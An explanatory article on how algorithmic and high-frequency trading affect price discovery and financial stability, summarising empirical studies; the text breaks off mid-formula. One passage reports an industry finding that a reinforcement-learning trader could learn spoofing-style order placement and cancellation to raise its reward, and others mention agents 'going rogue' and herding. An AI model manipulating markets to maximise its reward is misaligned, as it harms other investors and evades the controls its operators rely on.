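# Price discovery and financial stability in algorithmic markets

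## What price discovery and financial stability mean, and who trades by algorithm

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides on orders to buy and sell, or carries them out. On the large share and futures exchanges, programs now post most of the prices at which anyone can trade. Economists judge algorithmic trading by its effects on price discovery and financial stability. Price discovery is the process by which trading and quoting bring information about an asset's value into its price. Financial stability is roughly the ability of markets and financial firms to keep working through a shock.

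### Prices and pricing errors

Economists often split an asset's price *p* into two parts, *p* = *m* + *s*. Here *m* is the value that the available information supports, and *s* is the pricing error, the temporary gap between the price and that value. Suppose a share trades at 100 dollars, its value given everything investors know. The company then announces a contract that raises this value to 102 dollars. Nobody has traded on the news yet, so the price is 2 dollars too low. Quick traders buy, sellers raise their offers, and the quoted price rises in steps to 102 dollars.

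| Moment | Value *m* | Price *p* | Pricing error *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| News arrives | 102 | 100 | −2 |
| First purchases | 102 | 101.20 | −0.80 |
| Further purchases | 102 | 101.80 | −0.20 |
| Quote has caught up | 102 | 102 | 0 |

Faster price discovery means less time spent in the middle rows. If buyers had bought too eagerly and pushed the price to 103, *s* would be +1 and the price would have to come back down. Nobody observes *m* directly, so researchers use statistical models to infer it from which price changes persist and which reverse.

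A share can have a pricing error of zero and still trade at a price that differs from its true value. Suppose the new contract will lose money, and anyone could find this out by spending a month on the company's accounts, but nobody has. The share is worth 97 but trades at 102, and *s* is zero because *m* covers only the information available. Price informativeness is a broader concept that describes how much a price reveals about the asset's value, including value not yet publicly known. A market can absorb announcements in milliseconds and still have prices that are not very informative.

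### How orders become prices

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell a certain number of shares at a certain price. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price any seller will accept is the ask, and the difference is the bid-ask spread. Depth is the number of shares on offer at and near those prices. Suppose the bid is 99.99 and the ask is 100.01, with 300 shares for sale at 100.01 and another 400 at 100.03. Someone who wants 600 shares at once buys the first 300 and then 300 of the next 400, pays 100.02 on average, and leaves the ask at 100.03. An order's price impact is how far it moves the price. If 10,000 shares had been for sale at 100.01, the same order would not have moved the ask. Liquidity is the ease of trading a given amount quickly without moving the price much, so the second book is more liquid.

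Many of the offers in the book come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and who earn the difference between the two prices. Linton and Mahmoodzadeh (2018), in *Implications of high-frequency trading for security markets*, point out that buyers and sellers do not arrive at the same time or the same rate, so the market maker ends up holding shares whose price may fall. The bigger worry is adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone who has better or earlier information. In the example above, the ask of 100.01 is out of date as soon as the company announces its contract. A fast trader who buys all 300 shares at that price costs the market maker 1.99 a share, or about 600 dollars. Ordinary customers bring in one cent a share, so the market maker must trade 199 shares with them to recover the loss on each share sold to the fast trader.

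This is where speed comes in. In a well-known 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom, which Linton and Mahmoodzadeh use to explain the spread, a dealer who can change quotes before informed traders reach them can afford a narrow spread, and a slow dealer has to charge everyone more. They also put a number on the danger, by treating a standing offer as an option that the market maker gives away free: other traders have the right, but no obligation, to trade at the quoted price. As a fraction of the share price, the option's value is approximately

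σ√τ / √(2π)

where σ is the share's volatility and τ is the time for which the offer stands unrevised. For a 100-dollar share with volatility of 20% a year, an offer left alone for one second of trading time gives away about a third of a cent per share. If volatility rises to 80%, the figure is 1.3 cents, more than the one cent the market maker earns. Because of the square root, reacting a thousand times faster cuts the cost only to about a thirtieth, but in a business with margins of a cent that is worth a lot of engineering.

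### What stability means here

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a stable financial system as one that supplies vital services to households and businesses in a way that "absorbs rather than amplifies shocks". By this definition, prices can fall steeply in a stable system. If news cuts a company's value by 10% and its shares fall 10%, that is price discovery. Instability starts when the fall itself forces further selling, or when buyers disappear and firms can no longer raise money or shed risk in markets they depend on.

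Such episodes are uncommon and therefore hard to study. Averages over ordinary days give little information about tail risk, which is the risk of rare, very large losses. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US shares temporarily lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. On 15 October 2014, US government bond prices swung violently, mostly within half an hour, without any apparent economic news to explain the moves.

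A systemic externality is a cost that a trader's strategy puts on the rest of the market but not on the trader. When a fund sells a large holding in a hurry, it pushes the price down and gets less for what it sells. But it does not bear the losses of everyone else who owns the asset, some of whom have borrowed against it and must now find cash for their lenders. The Bank of England says mass sell-offs happen partly because individual institutions may not take account of the collective effect of their actions. The market as a whole can therefore be fragile even if every firm manages its own risks sensibly.

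### Five kinds of program

"Algorithmic trading" covers programs with very little in common. The differences that matter most for price discovery and stability are how long a program's decisions take to play out and what it reacts to.

| Kind of program | Usual horizon | What it reacts to |
|---|---|---|
| Execution algorithm | Minutes to a day | A customer's order, trading volume, the state of the order book |
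| High-frequency market maker or arbitrageur | Microseconds to minutes | Quotes and trades in this market and related ones, headlines |
| Rule-based fund | Days to months | Past prices, measured volatility |
| Reinforcement-learning trader | Any, often short | Market data, and the rewards its earlier actions earned |
| LLM trader | Minutes to months | Text such as news and company reports, as well as prices |

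An execution algorithm carries out a trade that an investor has already decided to make. A pension fund that wants a million shares would push the price up if it sent one order, so a program splits the order into pieces and spreads them over the day and across exchanges. A common version is designed to match the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of the day's trades with larger trades counting for more.

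High-frequency trading (HFT) firms react very fast and hold positions briefly. They mostly trade their own money, cancel many of their orders soon after sending them, and try to end the day holding almost nothing. Some are market makers. Others are arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between assets that should move together. For example, the S&P 500 index of US shares trades as a futures contract in Chicago and as a fund in New York. When the price of one moves first, a program buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. Linton and Mahmoodzadeh also count programs that trade on news text and programs that bet on the next short-term price move as HFT. Exchanges became faster too. The London Stock Exchange's matching system took about 600,000 microseconds to handle an order before 2000 and 113 in 2011.

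Rule-based funds are slow by comparison, but they can be large. A trend-following fund buys what has been rising and sells what has been falling. A volatility-targeting fund tries to keep the size of the swings in its own value constant, so it reduces its holdings when markets become more volatile. A fund with a 10% annual target might be fully invested when shares have a volatility of 10%. If their volatility doubles to 20%, the fund must sell half its shares, whatever its managers think they are worth.

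With reinforcement learning, people specify a reward, such as trading profit, and the program finds by trial and error which actions increase it, so nobody writes the rule it ends up following. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body for wholesale markets, notes that a program seeking better execution could learn to place large orders and quickly cancel them, which is a form of market manipulation. A program built with reinforcement learning can do the job of market making, so a single program can belong in two rows of the table.

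An LLM trader is a trading agent that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to make its decisions. A conventional trading system may use a language model just to read the news. In one of FMSB's illustrative cases, a currency dealer uses language models to turn news feeds and central bank data into a numerical signal of market mood. Other models use that signal to predict prices, and a separate algorithm sets the quotes. The language models don't set quotes themselves because they are too slow.

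### How much of the market they account for

Estimates of algorithmic trading's share of the market vary, partly because definitions differ. Estimates from 2022, which The Trade's *Beyond the Data* attributes to JP Morgan and Bloomberg, put it at roughly 60–73% of US share trading, 40–50% of European share trading and more than 70% of futures trading. These figures include more than high-frequency trading (HFT). The often-repeated figure of 75% for HFT in the United States dates from 2009. For Europe, the EU's markets regulator studied 100 stocks in May 2013 and estimated HFT at 24–43% of the value traded, depending on how it identified HFT, according to *ESMA* (2014), a summary by the law firm CMS.

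Japan requires high-speed traders to register, so its official figures are cleaner. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025), with data to June 2025, they account for 32–37% of the value of share trading in Tokyo each month, but about 75% of new orders and 85% of cancellations. At the Osaka Exchange, which lists futures and options, they send around 99% of orders and account for roughly 35–50% of trading by value. The gap between orders and trades matters for price discovery because a quote can add information to the price even if no one trades on it. Only about 15% of high-speed trading in Tokyo shares is market making, another 15% is arbitrage, and around 45% is bets on the direction of prices.

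Almost all of this is software that follows rules people wrote or statistical forecasts people chose. Newer AI has a much smaller role. FMSB found that trading firms most often use it inside small modules of larger systems, for example to forecast the volumes that an execution algorithm needs. Conventional limits on price, order size and total position apply before the model's output can affect the market, and human traders can step in. FMSB knew of no generative AI (models that produce text or other content) used directly in trading, and of no fully autonomous system. Its evidence comes from discussions with its own members, who have an interest in describing their controls as adequate, but other sources support the main point.

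The largest of those is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of 196 firms, 86% use AI. Among the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80% have AI agents, meaning systems that can take actions towards a goal, but most of these agents support human decisions. 46% have agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, have agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement. At most 9% let agents execute trades or plan to within the next year. The results are self-reported and cover banks and insurers as well as trading houses, so a few specialist traders could already give agents much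 more autonomy.

In November 2026, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater similarly said they do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting. The traders in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, who have a stake in the question, expected to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and because personal relationships still matter in the business. Nearly half of the firms surveyed in Lyudvig (2026), *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, already have generative AI in production in some role, so autonomous trading may now depend more on permission than on technology.

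### Why the two goals might conflict

The Bank of England expects wider use of AI in trading to get new information into prices faster. It also discusses Jonathan Hall's 2024 argument that a market of autonomous AI traders might be more informationally efficient than a market of human traders but less resilient to shocks, because the programs could hold similar positions and sell together. AI could also make markets more resilient, since better risk management might leave fewer funds exposed to forced sales, and portfolios tailored to each investor might make holdings less alike. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned in November 2026 to the problem of agents at different institutions responding to similar information.

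The contract announcement shows how the same behaviour can help price discovery and harm stability. Suppose a hundred programs read the headline in the same way and buy within a millisecond. The price goes from 100 to its new value of 102 almost at once, so hardly anyone trades at a stale price. If the headline is false, or all hundred programs misread it in the same way, the price goes to 102 just as quickly even though the value is still 100, and trend-following programs may buy more because the price has risen. If a hundred traders had read the news separately and made different mistakes, many of those mistakes would have cancelled out. But the programs all make the same mistake, and the few traders who know better have only a millisecond to sell against them.

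## How algorithms bring existing information into prices faster

Fast trading programs rarely use information that others could not also find. They react to public headlines, or to a change in a Chicago futures price that New York prices do not yet reflect. Their trades bring available information into the price sooner but do not, at least directly, increase the amount of information in it. In terms of *p* = *m* + *s*, the programs shrink the pricing error *s* faster, while the value *m* is based on the same facts as before.

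### Three routes into the price

The simplest way for an algorithm to bring news into prices is to change its quotes, which requires no trade. Suppose a market maker's program bids 99.99 for a share and offers it at 100.01. A good employment figure comes out, the S&P 500 futures contract jumps by 0.2%, and this share usually moves one for one with the index. The program cancels both orders and posts 100.19 and 100.21, so the price reflects the news before anyone has bought or sold a share. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, describe the same reaction in IBM shares, where an index arbitrageur will buy at the old offer if it stays up. Linton and Mahmoodzadeh add that news about one company is a reason to revise quotes on every related share, which in practice means all shares, a task no human dealer can do.

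Arbitrage carries information from one market to another. Suppose a dollar buys 150 yen and a euro costs 165 yen. A euro should cost 1.10 dollars, but someone is still bidding 1.102. A program converts a million dollars into 150 million yen, the yen into 909,091 euros, and the euros back into 1,001,818 dollars. Each trade helps close the gap by moving an exchange rate. Selling euros for dollars, for example, pushes the euro down towards 1.10. Chaboud and co-authors found that algorithmic arbitrage made currency prices more efficient.

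Arbitrage can make prices more accurate but trading more expensive. If a price gap opens because a dealer was slow to react to news, the dealer loses money to arbitrageurs on a stale quote. Foucault and co-authors, whose work is described in *High-Frequency Trading and Systemic Risk* (Sánchez Serrano, 2021), call such opportunities "toxic". In their currency data, markets were less liquid on days when more of the opportunities were toxic and arbitrageurs had a bigger speed advantage.

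A program can also trade against a pricing error that has nothing to do with news. Suppose a pension fund is selling a large holding in slices, and the price falls from 100 to 99.96 although nothing about the company has changed. A program that recognises the pattern buys at 99.96 and sells at 99.99 when the price recovers. It makes 3 cents a share, and its buying gets the fund a better price for the remaining slices. But a program could instead sell alongside the fund and buy back at a lower price. That would push the price further from value, and the fund would receive less for its shares. Theory alone can't show which is more common.

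### When New York automated its quotes

It is hard to show that algorithms improve markets, because they tend to go where trading is already easy. Algorithmic trading on the New York Stock Exchange grew between 2001 and 2005 as spreads narrowed, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other. Hendershott and colleagues found a better test in the exchange's switch to automatic quoting. Until 2003, its market makers, called specialists, had to publish the best bid and ask by hand, and their clerks typed all day and barely kept up. The exchange then introduced "autoquote", software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. Six large, active stocks got it on 29 January 2003, over 200 more followed in the next two months, and the rest got it on 27 May.

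For four months, some stocks had autoquote while others did not yet. Hendershott and colleagues compared the two groups, 1,082 stocks in all, on the same days, so a general rise or fall in the market could not explain the difference. Autoquote gave programs fresher information, and electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) rose by about 50% in the most active fifth of stocks. They measured algorithmic trading by the number of messages relative to the dollars traded, and used only the part of the increase that the autoquote timetable explains.

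In the largest fifth of stocks, the quoted spread narrowed by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), against an average of about 5.3. The effective spread, which compares the price traders actually paid with the midpoint between bid and ask, narrowed by 0.17 basis points, against an average of about 3.6. On a typical 46-dollar share, the drop in the effective spread is less than a tenth of a cent. Screens also began showing fresher quotes, but Hendershott and colleagues concluded that this alone would almost certainly have widened the measured effective spread, not narrowed it.

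*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) concludes that algorithmic trading makes quotes more informative. A one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading cut the adverse-selection part of the spread, which averaged only about 2 basis points, by about 1.2 basis points. Price changes that came with trades also shrank sharply, while those that came without trades grew. Before autoquote, much of the news entered prices when informed traders traded against stale quotes. Afterwards, market makers were updating their quotes before those trades could happen.

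The researchers had expected competition among programs to cut what market makers earned per trade, but those earnings rose. They attribute this to the time and money needed to build good algorithms, which let the few firms that already had them in 2003 keep part of the saving. The number of shares on offer at the best prices fell, though by proportionally less than the spread.

The instrument gave reliable results only for the largest two-fifths of stocks. The test showed no clear effect on spreads for smaller companies, but this is weak evidence either way because most of them got autoquote on the last day, which left hardly anything to compare them with.

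### Which orders move the price towards value

*High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) uses Nasdaq data on 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009. Unlike message counts, these data show who is trading, because they label the trades of 26 high-frequency firms. They also show which side of each trade took liquidity, by trading at once against a standing order, and which side supplied it, by having posted that order.

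Their state-space model, a statistical method for inferring things that nobody observes directly, splits the price into value and pricing error second by second:

*p*ₜ = *m*ₜ + *s*ₜ

*m*ₜ = *m*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ, with *w*ₜ = κ*x̃*ₜ + μₜ

*s*ₜ = φ*s*ₜ₋₁ + ψ*x*ₜ + υₜ

Here *p* is the logarithm of the midpoint between bid and ask, and *x* is the high-frequency firms' net buying in that second, in dollars. *x̃* is the part of *x* that trading in the previous ten seconds did not predict. Value follows a random walk, so each change *w* is permanent and does not help predict the next one. The pricing error fades at a rate set by φ, which was about one half in large stocks, so an error of 4 cents would shrink to 2 cents after one second, 1 cent after two, and a quarter of a cent after four. The terms μ and υ cover whatever the firms' trading does not explain.

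The two coefficients that matter are κ and ψ. If κ is positive, the firms tend to buy when value is rising and sell when it is falling. If ψ is negative, they tend to buy when the price is below value and sell when it is above. Both signs count as helping price discovery. Three orders in a 100-dollar share show how this works:

| Situation | Value | Price before | Program's order | Price after | Pricing error, in cents | Effect |
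|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news, quote has not moved | 100.04 | 100.00 | Buys | 100.03 | −4 to −1 | Helps |
| No news, a fund's selling has pushed the price down | 100.00 | 99.96 | Buys | 99.99 | −4 to −1 | Helps |
| No news, a fund's selling has pushed the price down | 100.00 | 99.96 | Sells | 99.93 | −4 to −7 | Harms |

The model has to infer the values in the second column from which price changes last.

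Brogaard and colleagues estimated the model separately for each stock and each day. For large stocks the average coefficients, in basis points per 10,000 dollars of net buying, were:

| Orders | κ, high-frequency firms | κ, other traders | ψ, high-frequency firms | ψ, other traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity-taking | 0.55 | 0.34 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Liquidity-supplying | −0.55 | −0.43 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

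When high-frequency firms took liquidity, they traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary ones, and did so more strongly per dollar than other traders. When their liquidity-taking and liquidity-supplying orders were combined, $100,000 of unexpected net buying by these firms was associated with a lasting price rise of about 2 basis points. The same pattern held in medium-sized stocks and on the most volatile days, but in small stocks the combined effect was indistinguishable from zero.

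The unfavorable signs for liquidity-supplying orders reflect adverse selection and don't mean that market making harms price discovery. Every trade has two sides, so if takers buy just before value rises, suppliers must be selling just before it rises. The model also leaves out a market maker's contribution when it revises a quote before anyone trades on it, because that information ends up in μ. Given the autoquote result, this omission seems serious. The model measures how well informed the firms' trades are, but probably understates how much their quotes contribute.

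Liquidity-taking by high-frequency firms predicted price changes for three to four seconds, and liquidity-taking by other traders did so for eight to nine. Much of the information the high-frequency firms reacted to was public: economic announcements, market-wide price moves, and imbalances between buy and sell orders in the book.

Unlike the autoquote study, this one had no natural experiment. Brogaard and colleagues say nobody knows how the other traders would have behaved without the fast firms. The data also leave out high-frequency trading by large banks such as Goldman Sachs. The average results make it unlikely that pushing prices away from value was the firms' main business, but they don't rule out that a few firms did it some of the time.

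### The same question in 42 markets

Boehmer, Fong and Wu (2020), in *Algorithmic trading and market quality*, took the question outside the United States, using data from 42 stock markets in 37 countries between 2001 and 2011, with about 21,500 companies in an average year. Twenty-two of the markets introduced co-location during this period, which lets traders put their computers next to the exchange's own. The study treats these introductions as a natural experiment and compares the year before with the year after.

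Researchers measured efficiency by checking whether a price change over ten or thirty minutes helps to predict the next one, which it shouldn't if the price already reflects the available information. More algorithmic trading brought the correlation between successive changes closer to zero and narrowed spreads. It also lowered large investors' trading costs, measured by how far their average price for the day's order was from the opening price. This is a more demanding test than the spread, because a fund that needs all afternoon to buy its shares may pay much more as the price rises, even if the spread is narrow.

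But volatility also rose, both within the day and from one day to the next. Some of this increase reflects faster price discovery, since a price that jumps from 100 to 102 has more short-term volatility than one that rises over several hours. Boehmer and colleagues therefore held efficiency and spreads constant, and in a further test controlled for company news. Algorithmic trading still raised volatility, even on days without news. On days when algorithmic trading was associated with more volatility, it also tended to be associated with wider spreads, so the extra volatility did not come with extra liquidity. Boehmer and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. A single correlation only roughly measures how quickly prices absorb news, but at least part of the extra volatility seems likely to be noise.

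The results were again worse for small companies' stocks. In the smallest third, efficiency hardly improved, the effective spread narrowed only about half as much as in the largest third, and volatility rose more on most measures. Large investors' costs of trading these stocks did not clearly fall.

Co-location is a less clean test than autoquote because an exchange chooses when to offer it and may upgrade other things at the same time. A second test, which used markets without co-location as a comparison group, gave similar results. *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012), an earlier review by the UK Government Office for Science, drew on more than 50 commissioned papers and also found that prices had become more efficient. It described this as consistent with the idea that computers link markets together, but warned against overstating the gains.

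### Would the information have arrived anyway?

Linton and Mahmoodzadeh quote the economist Paul Krugman's 2009 objection that the stock market is supposed to direct capital to its best uses, and it is hard to see how placing an order a thirtieth of a second sooner helps. The evidence partly supports him. If a fast firm's information is worthless after four seconds, the price would probably have reflected it within a few more seconds anyway, and companies don't base decisions such as whether to build a factory on the last four seconds of their share price.

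Fast firms may bring some information into prices only shortly before slower traders would have done so themselves. Brogaard and colleagues cite Hirschey's finding that when high-frequency firms take liquidity in one second, other traders tend to do the same soon afterwards. *Who Knows?*, a study that uses the same type of model over hourly intervals, found that aggressive orders from agents, who trade for clients, accounted for 25% of the variance of changes in value, while those from principals, who trade for themselves, accounted for almost none. Principals are not necessarily fast traders, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the view that speed matters within seconds and hardly at all over an hour.

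One reply is that people trade during those seconds. In the large Nasdaq stocks, trades took place in about one second out of five throughout the day. In an earlier version of their paper, *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2013), Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan argue that temporary price movements can lead unsophisticated investors to buy when they should be selling. That is true, but an investor who trades at a random moment should gain from pricing errors about as often as they lose from them. The sums are also small. In large stocks, the high-frequency firms took in about $36 for every $1 million they traded, before exchange fees.

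The stronger case for speed is that it narrows spreads, which investors pay whether or not there is any news. Linton and Mahmoodzadeh compare market makers with airport currency booths. A booth typically sets its rates for the whole day, so it needs very wide spreads to protect itself, perhaps 30% on the day before an election. A market maker who can revise quotes at once needs much less protection, so reacting to news a few seconds faster makes trading cheaper for the rest of the day. This happened in New York in 2003, and investors could benefit even if none of them needed the news four seconds sooner.

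Sánchez Serrano reports a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange has two opposite effects on the spread. Market makers can revise their quotes sooner, which narrows it, but they also encounter fast speculators more often, which widens it. The spread tends to narrow when news is frequent and widen when many high-frequency traders are competing.

The benefit also shrinks as everyone speeds up. The square-root formula for the value of a standing offer shows by how much, again for a 100-dollar share with volatility of 20% a year:

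| Time before the offer is revised | Value given away per share |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.8 cents |
| 1 second | 0.33 cents |
| 1 millisecond | 0.01 cents |
| 1 microsecond | 0.0003 cents |

Thirty seconds is a realistic starting delay because, before autoquote, the New York exchange's software waited that long for a specialist to update a quote before stepping in. Cutting the delay from thirty seconds to one saves about a cent and a half per share, which is a lot when the whole spread is a few cents. Cutting it from a millisecond to a microsecond saves about a hundredth of a cent, before subtracting the cost of the race, and only if the traders on the other side don't speed up too. Krugman's objection is weak against replacing clerks with computers but much stronger against replacing fast computers with faster ones.

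## Whether fast algorithms discourage research into new information

Producing the information that fast programs bring into prices costs money. Analysts read accounts, interview customers and build forecasts because they hope to trade on what they learn before the price reflects it. If fast programs take part of the profit from those trades, analysts may do less research, and prices may become less informative.

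### Why research needs imperfect prices

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that prices cannot reveal all information if research is costly. If they did, anyone could learn the results of research by looking at the price, so nobody would pay for it, and there would be no results for the price to reveal. But if nobody did research, the first investor to do some could make a large profit. The market settles between these extremes, where research earns just enough to cover its cost. This balance also requires some people to trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Without them, an informed investor's orders would reveal the information at once.

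If we leave out interest, the settling point in their model is

Var(value | price) / Var(value | research) = *e*²ᵃᶜ

The left side divides the uncertainty of someone who sees only the price by that of someone who has done the research. On the right, *c* is the cost of research and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If research were free, the ratio would be 1 and the price would be as informative as the research. If *ac* is 0.05, the price leaves about 11% more variance than the research does. If research costs four times as much, the price leaves about 49% more.

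A program that trades ahead of informed investors has much the same effect as a higher research cost. The share in the earlier example trades at $102 but is worth $97 because its new contract will lose money. A fund spends $200,000 to find this out. It sells 100,000 borrowed shares at an average of $100, since its own selling pushes the price down, and buys them back at $97 after the company reports the loss. The trade makes $300,000, or $100,000 after research costs. If a program detects the steady selling after the first few thousand shares and sells ahead of the fund, the fund gets less for the rest.

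| Share of trading profit lost | Fund's average selling price | Trading profit | Profit after research cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| 20% | 99.40 | $240,000 | $40,000 |
| One third | 99.00 | $200,000 | 0 |
| 40% | 98.80 | $180,000 | −$20,000 |

If *G* is the trading profit without the program and *c* is the cost of research, research is profitable only while the share of *G* lost to the program is below 1 − *c*/*G*, which is one third here. A fund that expects to lose 40% won't read the accounts, and the price will stay at 102 until the company reports.

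### Trading on someone else's research

In a model by Yang and Zhu, a "back-runner" knows nothing about the company but uses past orders to infer what an informed investor knows. The investor responds by doing less research and by adding random trades as camouflage, so prices reveal less. Baldauf and Mollner (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance*, describe fast traders who wait until the flow of orders gives a strong enough signal of the share's value and then trade against outdated quotes. When these traders get faster, investors do less research and the bid-ask spread narrows. A market maker who meets fewer informed investors faces less adverse selection, so a narrow spread can be a sign that investors are doing less research.

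Investors believe that programs do this. In an industry survey that Linton and Mahmoodzadeh cite, investors compared fast traders to ticket touts who buy up a section of the stadium and resell it to the fans. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, found some evidence for the complaint in Canadian regulatory data. High-frequency firms sent more orders in the same direction as an institution while it was carrying out a large trade. High-frequency trading was associated with higher costs for large, informed trades and lower costs for small, uninformed ones. However, a British study found no significant effect on institutions' costs, and in the 42 markets that Boehmer and colleagues studied, algorithmic trading lowered large investors' costs on average. An average can still hide a loss for the few investors who do original research, because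 most large trades come from funds that are tracking an index or handling deposits and withdrawals.

### What prices contain before earnings announcements

Nobody can observe directly how much research investors do. But companies report their earnings every quarter, and the report shows what a diligent researcher could have worked out earlier. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, used this to build a measure called the price jump ratio:

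jump ratio = return from day −1 to day +2 / return from day −21 to day +2

All days are trading days, and day 0 is the day of the announcement. If a share gains 10% over the whole period and 4 percentage points of that come around the announcement, the ratio is 0.4. A higher ratio means that less of the news was in the price beforehand.

Weller's data cover 54,879 stock-quarters, each covering one company in one quarter. Because programs choose what to trade, Weller used only the differences in algorithmic trading that come from share price levels. US shares mostly trade in steps, or ticks, of one cent. One cent is 0.1% of a 10-dollar share but only 0.01% of a 100-dollar share, and programs trade more when the tick is small relative to the price. With this method, Weller found that an increase of one standard deviation in algorithmic trading reduced the information in prices by 9–13%, as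 early as a month before the announcement.

The method works only if the share price affects research solely through algorithmic trading. This is a strong assumption, because companies with low-priced shares are often smaller or struggling and may attract different investors. A relatively wide tick also changes the cost of trading for everyone.

A government trial avoids the first of these problems. In October 2016, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began the two-year Tick Size Pilot, which raised the tick from one cent to five for about 1,200 randomly chosen companies and left it at one cent for about 1,400 others. All the companies were worth $3 billion or less. A wider tick makes speed less of an advantage, because a program must bid $20.05 rather than $20.01 to get ahead of a $20.00 bid, and quotes need updating less often. Lee and Watts (2018), in *Tick Size Tolls*, found that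 algorithmic trading fell by about 11% on average across four measures.

Before earnings announcements, the prices of the companies with wider ticks became better predictors of the results. People also looked at more of these companies' filings on the regulator's website, which is more direct evidence of research, but the increase was only 1–4%. The shares moved about 4% less closely with the market index, which Lee and Watts take as a sign of more company-specific information. The jump ratio fell by 4–5%, but this result was of borderline statistical significance, and the abstract of the published version, *Tick Size Tolls* (2021), doesn't mention it. When the earnings came out, prices moved about 7% less over the first two days, with no sign that they took longer to finish adjusting. Some of the price discovery seems to have moved from after the announcement to before it.

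Because regulators assigned the ticks at random, this is good evidence that wider ticks led to more research. It is weaker evidence about algorithms, because the trial changed other things too. Bid-ask spreads widened by about 24 basis points and trading volume fell by about 18%. Two other studies of the trial found that trading became cheaper for institutions and more expensive for small investors. Funds may have done more research because large trades cost less, which could have happened even if no program had been trading ahead of them. The trial also provides little evidence about large companies. For small companies, the earlier studies found little or no gain from speed, so even a modest loss of research could outweigh that gain.

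### Taking liquidity and supplying it

Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, argue that Weller's measures of algorithmic trading combine taking liquidity and supplying it, which have opposite effects. They trained a machine-learning model on the same type of labelled Nasdaq data that Brogaard and colleagues used, so that it could estimate high-frequency firms' activity from public figures such as volume and depth. They then applied it to 8,314 US shares from 2010 to 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in liquidity-taking by high-frequency firms was associated with 18% less information in prices before earnings announcements, while the same increase in liquidity-supplying was associated with 9% more.

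This makes economic sense because a program that trades aggressively may take an informed investor's profit, while one that posts good quotes lets the investor trade cheaply. Liquidity-taking was also associated with 21% less trading by patient informed investors, who build up positions gradually, but with little change in trading by impatient ones. The two main estimates aren't independent evidence, though, because both use Weller's method, with the level of the share price as the only source of variation. They have opposite signs because the share price has one overall relationship with the jump ratio, and high-priced shares attract more liquidity-taking and less liquidity-supplying. The data can't show which of those two differences matters. Ibikunle and colleagues advise against reading the figures as sharp causal effects.

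There is similar evidence for market making. On the New York Stock Exchange, designated market makers are firms that must keep quoting prices, which they now do with fast computers. Bhattacharya, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Do Designated Market Makers Facilitate Earnings News Discovery?*, found that where these firms traded more, people searched more for company information before earnings, and short sellers, who profit when a price falls, were more active ahead of bad news.

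### The investors who were not discouraged

If trading programs take the reward for research, informed investors' profits should fall as the programs spread. Garriott and Riordan (2020), in *Trading on Long-Term Information*, tested this with Toronto trading records for 307 stocks from 2005 to 2015. They looked for accounts that repeatedly built large positions in the right direction before surprising earnings reports. These accounts' combined profits before large surprises rose in nearly a straight line, to about 3 billion Canadian dollars by 2015, and their trading volume showed no trend after the financial crisis. When Garriott and Riordan repeated Weller's test on the Toronto data, they found no link between short-term trading and the information in prices.

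The informed investors hid their trading well by spreading their purchases over weeks and timing them for moments when uninformed trading was volatile. More than half of their orders were standing offers, and the price tended to move slightly in their favour as they traded. Garriott and Riordan identified fast traders by their ability to predict the market over the next five seconds. These traders sold to the informed investors before good surprises and bought from them before bad ones, so they were not exploiting them.

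This finding counts against the theory, but Garriott and Riordan selected investors who kept succeeding, so an investor who gave up research in 2008 because it no longer paid would hardly appear in the results. The study shows that patient research could still make money in a market full of algorithms, but not that as many people were doing it. In Toronto, about 80% of the price adjustment came in the week of the earnings report and the week after, even though well-informed investors had been trading for weeks. A high jump ratio may therefore mean that researchers have learned to hide what they know, in which case Weller's result would be a poor guide to how much research people do.

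### Predicting earnings years ahead

Quarterly earnings become public anyway, so finding them out a month early is worth only so much. Gider, Schmickler and Westheide (2021), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness*, tested whether share prices predict what companies will earn one to five years later. Among companies with similar earnings today, those with higher share prices should earn more in the future if investors know what they are doing. For each market and year, the researchers estimated

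*E*ₜ₊ₖ/*A*ₜ = *a* + *b* log(*M*ₜ/*A*ₜ) + *d* (*E*ₜ/*A*ₜ) + industry effects + error

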